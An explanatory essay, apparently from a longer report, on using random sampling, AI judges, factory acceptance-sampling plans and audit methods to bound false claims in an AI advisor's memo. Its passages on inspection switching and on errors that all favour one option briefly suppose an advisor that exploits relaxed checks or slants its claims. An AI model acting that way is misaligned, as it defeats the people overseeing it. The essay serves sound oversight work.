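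2. After each check, they update the weights with Bayes' theorem, so numbers that fit the results gain weight and the others lose it.
3. They rule out any number whose weight has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value or less.

The true number is unlikely to be ruled out by mistake. Its starting weight divided by its current weight behaves like a player's money in a fair game. It goes up or down with each check but stays the same on average. A player who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The true number therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out, no matter when the staff stop checking.

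This freedom loosens the bound. With equal starting weights, 30 clean checks of the fuel memo give a bound of 35 false claims, about twice the ordinary 17. If the staff expect few errors, they can tighten the bound by giving more starting weight to low error counts. With weights that are highest at zero false claims, decline as the count rises, and average ten false claims, the bound is 22. The guarantee holds even if their expectation is badly wrong, but the bound will then be looser. The staff have to fix the weights before the first check.

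The sample also stops representing the memo if the staff return it with a list of errors and the advisor fixes those and rewrites some other passages. Rechecking the same 30 claims would show only that the advisor had corrected the errors it was told about. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call for a fresh sample in such cases, or for a sequential method that the checkers chose before seeing any results.

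### Checkers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that the checker recognises every false claim in the sample. Suppose instead that a checker catches only 70% of them, perhaps because some sources are ambiguous or the last few claims get less attention. If a share p of the memo's claims is false, the checker will report errors at a rate of 0.7p. Thirty clean reports put an upper bound of 9.5% on this rate, so the upper bound on p is 9.5% divided by 0.7, or 13.6%. By the rule of three, the bound rises from about 10% to about 14%.

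In the version that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove, dividing by the catch rate requires that the checker have at least the stated chance of catching each false claim, whatever kind it is, and miss errors independently of one another. A checker who catches every wrong number but can't recognise a false statement about a contract might catch 70% of false claims on average. If all the false claims are about contracts, that checker will find none. False alarms matter less for the upper bound, because they can only make it higher than necessary.

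The staff also need to estimate the catch rate. They could slip 20 known false claims into a checker's pile and count how many the checker marks as errors. If the checker catches 14, the estimated rate is 70%, but with so few test claims the true rate could be as low as 49%. Using 49% raises the memo's bound to about 19%. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than an advisor's real ones. Having a second person independently recheck part of the sample would reveal real errors that the first checker missed, except those that both overlook.

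### A second AI that checks every claim

Verifying 30 claims may take the staff a week. A second AI system might check all 200 in minutes, but nobody knows how accurate its verdicts are. An old statistical design called double sampling can measure this. It uses a fast but unreliable method to measure everything and a slow but accurate one to measure a random part, which shows how far off the fast method is.

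Suppose humans check 30 random claims and the second AI checks all 200. Among the 170 claims the humans don't check, the AI flags 17 as false, or 10%. Among the 30 that both check, the AI flags two as false and the humans find three. The AI's count is therefore too low by one in 30, or 3.3 percentage points. Adding this to the 10% gives an estimate that 13.3% of the 170 claims, or about 23, are false.

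This is the basic form of "prediction-powered inference". According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the estimate is right on average however poor the AI's verdicts are, provided that humans check a random sample of the claims and judge them correctly. A bad AI checker can still make the estimate less precise than one based on the human verdicts alone. A refined version, PPI++, protects against this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight when they agree less with the human ones.

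The table below gives standard errors, in percentage points, calculated with the formulas from Chen and colleagues. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. The example is a memo in which 10% of claims are false, humans have checked 30 claims, and only the AI has checked the other 170.

| Second AI | Humans only | Basic method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of false claims, wrongly flags 2% of true ones | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
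| Catches 50% of false claims, wrongly flags 10% of true ones | 5.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

Under the basic method, the good AI checker makes 30 human checks about as informative as 60 would be, and under PPI++ they are more informative still. The poor checker adds almost nothing, even when PPI++ weights it properly. The table also assumes that the staff know the best weight, which they would have to estimate from the same 30 claims.

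These methods are better at estimating an error rate than at guaranteeing a low one. If the AI and the humans agree on all 30 claims, the calculated correction is zero and seems to have no uncertainty. But up to 17 of the AI's 200 verdicts could still be wrong, because the 30 correct verdicts are only a sample.

To get a guarantee about the errors the AI missed, the staff should sample the claims it passed. If the AI flags 20 of 200 claims, they can check and correct those 20, then check a random 30 of the other 180. If all 30 are true, up to 15 of the 180 may still be false. This is hardly better than the limit of 17 they would have got by checking 30 of the 200 without the AI. The AI may well have helped remove many errors from the memo, but the guarantee for the remaining claims still depends on how many of them people check.

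The AI could also steer humans towards claims that are likely to be false. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tested this kind of guided sampling on a small language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. With 200 checks, simple random sampling found 17 to 22 of the model's mistakes on average, depending on the dataset. Two methods guided by the model's own confidence found 70 to 85. The raw error rate in such guided samples is far higher than the model's overall error rate, so checkers have to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Even with that correction, one of the two methods estimated accuracy worse than simple random sampling.

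### Correcting the AI's count without new human checks

The staff might hope to measure the second AI's accuracy once and then trust it on every later memo. The formula for this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI systems that grade other AI systems:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

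Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the AI flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. The poor checker from the table has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. If it flags 14% of a memo's claims, the estimated error rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.90 − 1), or 10%. If it flags 8%, the formula gives −5%, which is impossible.

The correction's weak point is its denominator, Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.4, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by 2.5. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples. The correction takes less work, though, because it can reuse old measurements of the AI checker if the checker performs equally well on the new material.

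An AI judge's accuracy on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges grade the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions in mathematics and biology. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Using a judge's accuracy on one model to correct its grades of the other can even reverse a comparison. In one case, the corrected figures put the worse model ahead with apparent confidence. A leader who switches to a new advisor, or whose advisor gets an update, would therefore need to remeasure the accuracy of the AI that checks the advisor's claims.

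### When both AIs make the same mistakes

Suppose a second AI catches only 20% of false claims, and it passes all 200 claims in the memo. If it missed each error independently, it would miss 14 false claims only 4.4% of the time, so the staff could put the upper bound at 13. That is lower than the bound of 17 from 30 human checks, but it depends on knowing the 20% figure and on the AI having the same chance of catching every error. If the advisor and the second AI learned from the same outdated port handbook, the second AI will pass every claim based on it, however many there are.

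*Catching One in Five* (2026) found a similar catch rate for an AI judge, which detected roughly a fifth of the known error patterns in conversations where AI agents carried out transactions for customers. The paper concludes that, without independent data from humans, a report of no errors from such a judge sets no limit on the true error rate.

Direct evidence that AI systems share errors is harder to find in this work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) comes closest. It used an AI judge to test whether products and films recommended by language models existed in a given catalogue. The judge was wrong on 2% of items for a film catalogue, 8% for Yelp's listings and 22% for Amazon's. The models it was judging also made the fewest errors on films and the most on Amazon, so the judge was least reliable where the staff would need it most. This does not prove that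 the judge and the models share errors, since Amazon's catalogue could be harder for any checker. Fiedler's results are similarly ambiguous. A judge from the Gemma family did much worse on Gemma's biology answers than on Qwen's, but so did Mistral Large, which comes from another company.

Errors shared by the advisor and the second AI do not bias an estimate based on a fresh random sample of human checks. If the second AI shares ten of the advisor's errors and corrects all the others, human checks of 30 random claims from the remaining 190 would still have an 83% chance of finding at least one of the ten. But the second AI's agreement with the advisor would then be weak evidence.

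The people checking the claims also have to judge independently of the AI. In the catalogue study, the answer form showed people the AI judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls them towards agreeing with it. If the staff see "verified" next to a claim about berths, they may glance at the source instead of reading it, and the sample will then understate the AI's mistakes. They should record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. They should also work from original sources, such as the harbour master's records, because a web search may lead them to the same wrong page that misled both AIs.

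## Sampling inspection in factories

A leader who has a bound on the number of false claims in a memo still has to decide whether to accept the memo. Factories faced a similar problem a century ago. A buyer who receives 10,000 lamps cannot test them all, but still has to accept or reject the shipment. In acceptance sampling, the buyer tests a random sample and accepts the shipment if the sample contains no more than a preset number of bad lamps.

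Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method in the 1920s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the main American telephone company. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they set out to protect buyers from bad material at the lowest inspection cost. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The method also works on information, and *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes how to use it on batches of data that annotators have labelled.

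### Lots, samples and the two risks

A lot is the set of items that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole, such as the fuel memo's 200 checkable claims. In a simple plan, the buyer checks a sample of n items and accepts the lot if at most c of them, the acceptance number, are defective. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, stress that this count is a guide to action and not an estimate of the lot's quality. They also exclude from sampling the features that are vital to a product's function if inspectors can check them on every piece. Decisive claims belong in that category.

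Any plan that checks only some of the items can reject a good lot or accept a bad one. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot whose quality is normal for that producer. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot whose error rate is at the consumer's limit, which corresponds to the leader's tolerable error rate. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk as common choices.

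Suppose the staff check 30 claims in every memo and accept a memo only if all 30 are true, so n = 30 and c = 0. If the advisor gets 2% of its claims wrong, the staff accept 0.98^30, or 55%, of its memos and reject the other 45%. If it gets 10% wrong, they accept 0.9^30, or 4%. The staff therefore reject almost all of the bad memos, but also nearly half of the fairly good ones.

Allowing one error helps, provided that the sample grows too. The table shows the chance of acceptance under three plans.

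| Advisor's error rate | 30 checks, no errors allowed | 48 checks, one allowed | 65 checks, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 92% | over 99% |
| 2% | 55% | 75% | 96% |
| 5% | 21% | 30% | 59% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Each column gives points on a plan's operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the error rate. With 48 checks and c = 1, the staff accept as few of the memos with a 10% error rate as before, but they reject only 25% of the memos with a 2% error rate instead of 45%. This plan requires 18 more checks per memo.

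Grubbs (1949), in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, works from error rates to a plan. The user chooses an error rate to accept 95% of the time and a higher one to reject 90% of the time, then looks for the smallest sample that meets both requirements. For rates of 2% and 10%, that is the plan in the last column, with 65 checks and c = 3. A leader with time for only 30 checks per memo can't meet both requirements. Even the 65-check plan accepts 59% of memos with a 5% error rate, so it is poorly suited to a leader who would find 5% intolerable.

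These figures are for an advisor that gets each claim wrong with a fixed probability. The chances differ slightly for a single memo of 200 claims. If exactly four were false, the first plan would reject the memo 48% of the time. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a study of a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, calls the curve for a single lot Type A and the curve for a process Type B.

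### What happens to rejected memos

Dodge and Romig assumed that somebody inspects every remaining piece of a rejected lot and replaces the bad ones. The plan with the smallest sample may then require the most inspection. In one of their examples, a lot has 1,000 pieces, the consumer's limit is 3% defective, and the factory normally produces 0.45% defective. A plan that samples 75 pieces and allows no defective ones (n = 75, c = 0) rejects so many good lots that inspectors check an average of 340 pieces per lot. A plan that samples 170 and allows up to two (n = 170, c = 2) reduces the average to 205.

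The same holds for memos. If the staff check all 200 claims in every memo they reject, and the advisor's error rate is 2%, the 30-check plan averages 107 checks per memo and the 48-check plan averages 86.

Full checking of rejected memos also limits the errors that reach the leader, even if the advisor is bad. Under the 30-check plan, a very accurate advisor's memos contain few errors, and most of a very inaccurate advisor's memos fail and get corrected. The average share of false claims reaching the leader is highest, at about 1%, when the advisor's error rate is about 3%. Dodge and Romig called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. The limit is an average over many memos, so a single memo can be much worse, and it assumes that the checkers never miss an error.

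The staff could also save work by sampling in two stages. They would check 30 claims, accept the memo if all are true, and reject it if two or more are false. If exactly one is false, they would check another 30 and accept only if all of those are true. This plan accepts 73% of memos at a 2% error rate and 5% at a 10% rate. Those figures are close to those of the plan with 48 checks, but this plan takes only 40 checks on average at the 2% rate. Because the staff fix the rule in advance and the calculation covers both stages, the plan does not understate the risk of error, as stopping when the results look good would.

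### Tightening and relaxing inspection

Most buyers deal with the same supplier repeatedly, and their standards use the supplier's record. The best known is the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), or MIL-STD-105E, which covers "data or records" as well as physical goods. The user picks an acceptable quality level, which is the highest average error rate still satisfactory over a series of lots, and the tables give the sample size, n, and the largest number of errors allowed in the sample, c.

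The acceptable quality level is easy to misread as a guarantee about each lot. For a lot of 3,200 items and a level of 0.1%, the international standard ISO 2859-1 prescribes 125 checks with c = 0, according to *Partially specified prior* (2008). A lot with ten times that error rate would still pass 28% of the time. Much of the buyer's protection comes from rules that change the plan as the record develops. MIL-STD-105E has three levels of inspection and the following rules for switching between them:

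| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive lots pass with few defects in their samples, production is steady, and the user wants reduced inspection |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a halt | Five lots fail under tightened inspection |

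ISO 2859-1 has similar rules, but it requires a "switching score" of at least 30 for reduced inspection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. A newer American standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, ends tightened inspection only after five good lots and only if somebody has corrected the cause of the defects. For an advisor, that correction might mean removing an outdated port handbook from its sources.

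The staff could adapt these rules by checking 30 claims under normal inspection, 50 under tightened inspection and 12 under reduced inspection, always with c = 0. A memo with a 10% error rate would then pass 4% of the time under normal inspection, 0.5% under tightened and 28% under reduced. Ten straight passes under normal inspection mean 300 claims checked without an error, enough to rule out an error rate above 1% if the rate has stayed the same. Even an advisor with an error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing all ten.

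A plan with c = 0 does not suit an advisor whose usual error rate is 2%. There is a 75% chance that at least two of its first five memos would fail. Tightened inspection would then reject 64% of its memos, and the staff would probably soon have to stop using the advisor. If the leader accepts a 2% error rate, the plan with 65 checks and c = 3 is better, because it has only a 2% chance of leading to tightened inspection within five memos.

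The rules rely on a good record predicting good lots. An adaptive advisor that could tell when inspection was relaxed might take advantage of it. But sampling has a more basic problem, even with an honest advisor.

### When the sample reveals nothing about the rest

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that, under certain conditions, the errors in a sample give no information about the errors in the rest of the lot. Suppose the advisor has a 5% chance of getting each claim wrong, independently of the others, and the staff already know this. If they check 30 of 200 claims, the other 170 will contain 8.5 false ones on average, whether the staff find no errors in the sample or four.

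Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*, sets out the proof. The number of false claims in a memo of N claims follows a binomial distribution with error rate p. The number in a random sample of n, given the memo's total, follows the hypergeometric distribution. Combining the two with Bayes' theorem gives the probability of k errors among the unchecked claims after finding r in the sample:

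P(k | r) = C(N − n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − n − k)

The right-hand side does not contain r, so the number of errors found makes no difference.

When an advisor makes errors independently at a constant rate, the number of errors found in a sample of a memo's claims doesn't help predict the number in the rest. This seems to contradict common sense. If every memo had exactly ten false claims, finding three in the sample would leave only seven, so more errors in the sample would mean fewer in the rest. If some memos were much worse than others, finding errors in the sample would suggest a bad memo, with more errors in the rest. Independent errors at a constant rate make memos differ just enough for these two effects to cancel out.

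Under these conditions, rejecting memos achieves very little. If the advisor's error rate is 5%, the 30-check plan with c = 0 rejects 79% of memos. The accepted memos have an average error rate of 4.25%, which is below 5% only because their 30 checked claims are all true. The textbook chapter *Acceptance Sampling* gives a similar example, in which a plan rejects 18.5% of the lots from a process with 4% defects and the accepted lots still average 3.6%.

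A sample contains some information about the lot, because the checked items are part of it. Checking 30 of 200 claims reduces the variance of the estimated number of errors by 15%, the share of claims checked. Barnett was answering two critics who had concluded from Mood's result that a sample contains no information about the lot. The result does, however, undermine the practice of deciding from the sample whether to inspect the rest.

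What happens to the sample determines whether the leader should care about the whole lot or the remainder. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that the standard ISO 2859-2 judges lots with the sample included. This can mislead a buyer whose tests destroy the items, because a lot can be good enough before sampling and too poor afterwards. Verified claims stay in the memo, so the leader should judge the memo by the whole-lot figure, but use the figure for the remainder when about to act on an unchecked claim.

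### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician known for his work on quality in Japanese industry, used Mood's result to argue against routine sampling inspection. He reasoned that if a stable process has a known error rate, the buyer should inspect either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces this all-or-none rule to Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. To choose between the two, the buyer divides the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting a bad one through. The buyer should inspect every item if the error rate is above that ratio, and none if it is below, because inspection would then cost more than it saves.

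Suppose verifying a claim takes an hour and an unnoticed false claim causes 20 hours of extra work on average. Checking then saves time only if the advisor's error rate is above 1/20, or 5%. The staff should check nothing if the known error rate is 2% and everything if it is 8%.

Puntel objects that the buyer has to know the error rate accurately, which takes an initial inspection and then repeated ones, because the rate may change. The cost of a missed defect is also hard to estimate, and an unsure analyst may set it too high, so that full inspection becomes the usual answer. The second problem is worse for memos, because a false decisive claim does far more harm than most other errors. Deming still saw some use for sampling, and *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) lists acceptance sampling, "where appropriate", among the uses of statistics in industry.

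### Unknown and changing error rates

Mood's result applies only if the staff know the error rate. If they don't, each check helps them learn it, even if the rate is constant, and so affects what they should expect of the unchecked claims. Suppose the advisor is new and, before checking, every error rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, which Baudin (2017) applies to suppliers' records, then gives an expected error rate of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r errors in n checks. This is 3.1% after 30 checks with no errors and 12.5% after 30 checks with three errors.

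A sample is also informative when the error rate varies from memo to memo. Suppose nine in ten of the advisor's memos have an error rate of 1%, but one in ten relies on an outdated source and has a rate of 20%. If a sample of 30 claims from one memo contains no errors, the expected error rate among the memo's other claims is 1%. If the sample contains three errors, the expected rate is 15%, because the memo probably relies on the outdated source.

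Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, accepts that a stable process of acceptable quality needs no inspection. In his view, sampling protects the buyer against the bad lots that appear when a process goes out of control, which happens "sooner or later". In his experience, even the normal error rate usually varies between lots.

AI advisors probably vary at least as much as factories. In the mental health experiment, GPT-4o fabricated far more citations on some disorders than on others. False claims that share an outdated source also violate the assumption that errors are independent. For most memos, errors in the sample should therefore be evidence of errors in the rest.

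### An advisor with a long record

An advisor that has written many memos on one subject comes closest to meeting Mood's conditions. Suppose the staff have checked 30 claims in each of 200 past memos and found 120 errors in the 6,000 checks, a rate of 2%. By Laplace's rule, 30 clean checks in the next memo would leave the expected rate at 2.01%, and three errors would raise it only to 2.06%. If the advisor has not changed, the new checks provide almost no evidence about the unchecked claims.

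However, the staff cannot assume that it has stayed the same. Deming (1941), in *Statistical Inference*, observes that even a complete inspection of last month's production is only a sample of what the same machines would make under the same conditions. Past checks cannot show that those conditions still hold, so when the record is long, new checks are mainly useful for detecting a change.

A rule for detecting change can be more lenient than an acceptance rule. The staff could investigate the advisor whenever they find three or more errors among 30 claims. At the usual 2% error rate, this rule would raise a false alarm for only 2% of memos. If the rate jumped to 10%, the staff would have a 59% chance of noticing at the first memo and 83% by the second. A rise from 2% to 4% would be much harder to spot, taking between eight and nine memos on average. Totaling the errors over several memos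 would help detect such small changes.

When an alarm goes off, the advisor's long record is much less useful. Three errors in 30 checked claims could mean that only this memo is bad, or that the advisor is now worse on everything. The staff should look for the cause before deciding whether to trust the unchecked claims.

### Grouping an advisor's claims into lots

All of these methods depend on grouping similar items into lots. Dodge and Romig recommend that a lot contain only pieces made under essentially the same conditions, and they warn against combining batches that may differ in raw materials or manufacturing methods. The Department of Defense adds that the items should be of a single type and made at about the same time.

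For an AI advisor, the nearest equivalent of the machine is the model version, and the raw materials are the documents and search results the advisor works from. Its instructions and tools correspond to the manufacturing method, and the subject of a memo corresponds to the type of product. The analogy suggests that the staff should record these details for each memo. The model version matters most, and the staff may need to ask the provider for it, since an update can change the model without changing its name.

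Suppose the staff treat a month's ten memos as one lot, and the provider updated the model halfway through. The first five memos have an error rate of 1% and the last five have 10%. If the staff sampled 30 claims from all ten, with c = 0, they would accept the whole lot 18% of the time. With a separate sample of 30 from each half, they would accept the good half 74% of the time and the bad half only 4% of the time. Separate samples take twice as many checks, but with a single sample the staff would usually reject the good memos along with the bad ones.

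A single memo is a natural lot because the leader accepts or rejects it as a whole. But it may mix subjects on which the advisor performs very differently, such as a small northern port and the world oil market. For lots with identifiable parts, the Department of Defense suggests sampling each part in proportion to its size. If the plan depends on the port, the staff should treat the claims about it as a separate lot.

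A record builds up slowly when lots are narrow. If the leader gets two memos a month on fuel supply and the provider updates the model every four months, no version will reach the ten straight passes that reduced inspection requires. Counting passes from earlier versions would reach ten sooner, but it assumes that the update made no difference. A cautious compromise is to return to normal inspection after every update or change of subject, much as MIL-STD-105E requires when production becomes irregular. If the results then match the old record over several memos, the staff have some reason to combine the two.

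Corrected memos should not count towards the record. MIL-STD-105E ignores resubmitted lots when it applies the switching rules, because a lot that has failed and gone back for repair is poor evidence of what the process normally produces. Likewise, a memo that passes after staff have returned it with a list of errors shows little about how accurate the advisor's next first draft will be.

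## Sampling in financial audits

Factory inspectors usually count every bad lamp equally, but financial auditors measure errors in money, because one wrong entry in a company's accounts may be worth five dollars and another five million. American auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2315*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The international counterpart, ISA 530, appears in Britain as *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), from the British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Both standards leave the sample size to the auditor's judgement but set strict rules for what auditors do with the errors they find.

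### Tolerable misstatement and the risk of accepting it

Tolerable misstatement is the most error, in money, that an account can contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. It corresponds to the leader's tolerable error rate. When auditors sample only part of an account, the PCAOB tells them to set a lower limit for that part, to leave room for errors in the rest. In the fuel memo, nobody can check 100 of the 300 claims. If the leader would accept 30 false claims in total and fears that 15 of the uncheckable ones are false, the limit for the 200 checkable claims is 15. After 30 clean checks, up to 17 of those 200 could still be false, so the staff would need 33 clean checks.

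Auditors call their version of the consumer's risk the risk of incorrect acceptance, which is the risk that a sample supports an account that is materially wrong. They worry less about incorrect rejection, because an auditor who doubts a sound account does more work and ordinarily reaches the right answer. The same reasoning applies to a leader who has time for more checks. But with the rail line down in October, sending back a sound memo for two weeks could delay the first tanker.

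The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no errors, the risk of incorrect acceptance is acceptably low, but if the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be unacceptably high. The binomial formula supports this. If exactly 5% of a long list were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors 4.6% of the time, but it would contain two or fewer 42% of the time.

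### Projecting errors and dismissing them

Auditors have to project the errors in a sample to the whole population. In another PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement. Since the sample is a twentieth of the items, the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor compares this figure with the tolerable misstatement. Even a projection just below that limit is a bad sign, because the true error could easily exceed the limit.

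An error that looks like a fluke still belongs in the count, because nearly every error has some particular cause, and knowing the cause of one does not rule out others with different causes. Suppose the staff find one false claim among 30 and learn that the advisor misread a smudged table. If they set that error aside and report a clean sample, the upper bound on false claims falls from 28 to 17.

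ISA 530 therefore comes close to banning the practice. It defines an anomaly as an error that is demonstrably not representative of the population, and says anomalies arise only in "extremely rare" circumstances. The auditor must do additional work to obtain a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the remaining items. The AUASB's Australian edition has the same rule. A proven anomaly still counts as an error, but the auditor need not project it onto the population.

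For the smudged table, the staff would have to find and check every claim that relies on it. They would also need evidence that the advisor had not misread other tables. That could easily take longer than the original 30 checks, so counting the error will usually be simpler.

Audit firms do not apply the rule uniformly. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large firms. One firm prohibited its auditors from treating errors as anomalies. Another said its teams did this less than half the time when they used sampling, and needed no one's permission to do it. Respondents also said teams sometimes fail to project an error because the amount in the sample looks small.

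### Items to examine in full

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement could alone exceed the tolerable amount. Auditors then sample only from the remaining items. A memo's decisive claims should likewise be checked individually and excluded from the population to be sampled.

When the supporting document for a selected item is missing, the auditor can leave the item unexamined under AS 2315 if an error in it would not change the conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways to test it. Under ISA 530, the auditor treats an item as misstated if there is no suitable way to test it. If the port authority has lost the file on a sampled bridge and no other source exists, the staff should count that claim as false. They may draw a replacement only if the check does not apply to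 the item. ISA 530 gives the example of a properly voided cheque, and a sentence on the list that turns out not to be a claim would be similar.

The PCAOB also wants auditors to ask why the document is missing, since the reason may reflect on management's integrity. Someone checking an advisor should ask the same question if its claims often lead to documents that can't be obtained.

### What the memo leaves out

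A company can hide a debt by leaving it out of its records, and an auditor cannot find that debt by sampling the recorded ones. The PCAOB recommends sampling from a source that would include the missing items. An auditor looking for unrecorded purchases might sample payments the company made after the period ended and trace them back to its accounts. For unrecorded sales, the auditor might start from shipping documents.

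Checking the claims in the fuel memo can't reveal that the advisor left out the January ice, but a sample drawn from outside the memo could. Suppose the harbour master's log covers 90 days of last winter, and ice closed the harbour on 15 of them. If the staff read the entries for 20 random days, they have a 98% chance of seeing at least one closure, and they can then look for it in the memo. This only works if the omitted information is in the source they sample. The harbour log won't include a strike planned for this winter, and the staff have to think of consulting the log in the first place.

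The list of claims can be incomplete too. Auditors test a company's reports before sampling from them, for instance by checking that supplier invoices appear in the list of unpaid bills. If a language model split the memo into claims, the staff could pick ten random sentences from the memo and check that every claim in them is on the list.

### Errors and fraud

Fraud, unlike error, is intentional. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of each misstatement as well as its size, because fraud usually has broader implications than error. A clerk who mistyped one invoice has probably mistyped a few others, but a manager who forged one may also have lied to the auditors, who then have to reconsider whatever they accepted on that manager's word. Most misstatements are innocent. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review of the research up to the late 1980s, cites a survey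 of one large accounting firm's audits in which unintentional human error was the most likely cause.

It is hard to say what intent means for an AI advisor, but the staff can check whether its errors follow a pattern. If six sampled claims are false and all six make the port look better than it is, chance is a poor explanation, because six errors equally likely to favour the port or the road would all favour the port only 1.6% of the time. The cause could still be innocent, such as a promotional brochure among the advisor's sources. Under ISA 530, auditors who notice that errors share a feature may identify every item with that feature and test them all. The staff could likewise test every claim that relies on the brochure.

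If they find no such source, they should respond as auditors do to suspected fraud, by rechecking the advisor's earlier memos, including those on other subjects, and no longer accepting its account of where its figures came from. A random sample from a fixed list still lets them estimate an upper limit on the number of false claims, whether or not the advisor intended them. But false claims that serve a purpose are likely to do more damage than the same number of careless ones.

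### Monetary unit sampling

The usual method of sampling accounts can fail because errors are rare. The auditor estimates the total error from the sample and uses the spread of the sampled errors to calculate a margin of error. If the sample contains no errors, the estimate and the margin are both zero, as if the sample had proved the accounts perfect. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* calculates that when 1% of items are wrong and the auditor samples 100, the true error exceeds the method's upper limit 48.5% of the time, rather than the stated 2.5%.

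Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, developed monetary unit sampling with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it in 1963. The auditor draws individual dollars at random instead of invoices, then checks the whole invoice that each dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to come up on any draw as a $100 one.

A memo's claims have no dollar values, but the staff can give each claim a weight for how much the recommendation depends on it. Suppose they verify five decisive claims and give the other 195 weights that total 1,000:

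| Claims | Weight of each | Total weight | Chance of selection in 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 45% |
| 80 | 4 | 320 | 11% |
| 90 | 2 | 180 | 6% |

The staff list the claims one after another, so the first claim might occupy units 1 to 20 and the next units 21 to 24. They then draw 30 random numbers from 1 to 1,000 and check the claim that contains each number. Some claims will come up more than once, so the staff will check about 26 different claims on average. Auditors often take evenly spaced units from a random starting point instead, which produces fewer repeats.

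Suppose every claim they check is true. Each draw picks a unit at random, so the binomial formula applies to weight instead of the number of claims. For 30 checks with no errors, its upper bound of 9.5% is 95 of the 1,000 units. The rule of three gives 100.

A bound of 100 units would allow five false claims of weight 20 or fifty of weight 2. An unweighted sample of 30 would limit the number of false claims to 17, but if all 17 were among the heaviest, their weights would total 340 units. Weighted sampling therefore limits the most important errors much more tightly, provided the weights are right.

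### The Stringer bound

When a sample contains errors, Stringer's method takes account of how large they are. An invoice recorded at $1,000 that should have been $800 has a "taint" of 20%, the share of its recorded value that is wrong. The Stringer bound is

total × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + …]

where u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the Clopper–Pearson bounds for zero, one and two errors, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the taints, largest first. With 30 draws, u₀ is 9.5% and u₁ is 14.9%. If the staff find one claim that is simply false, its taint is 100% and the bound rises from 95 units to 149.

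Suppose instead that the memo puts the port's unloading capacity at 9,000 tonnes a day and the true figure is 8,100. The taint is 10%, and the bound rises only to about 100. A partial taint treats the claim as only partly false, which suits money better than advice. If the province needs 8,500 tonnes a day, a 10% error is enough to make the plan fail. It is safer to give every false claim a taint of 100%.

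In simulations, the Stringer bound is consistently too cautious. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, generated artificial ledgers of up to 10,000 items and planted errors in 2%, 5% or 10% of the items. They drew 1,000 samples from each ledger and calculated a 95% bound from every sample. In nearly every test, the Stringer bound covered the true error 98% to 100% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. In the most extreme case, with 2% of items overstated by 10% to 30% and samples of 100, the average bound was almost four times the level that 95% of the samples' error estimates fell below. An auditor who relies on such a bound may reject acceptable accounts.

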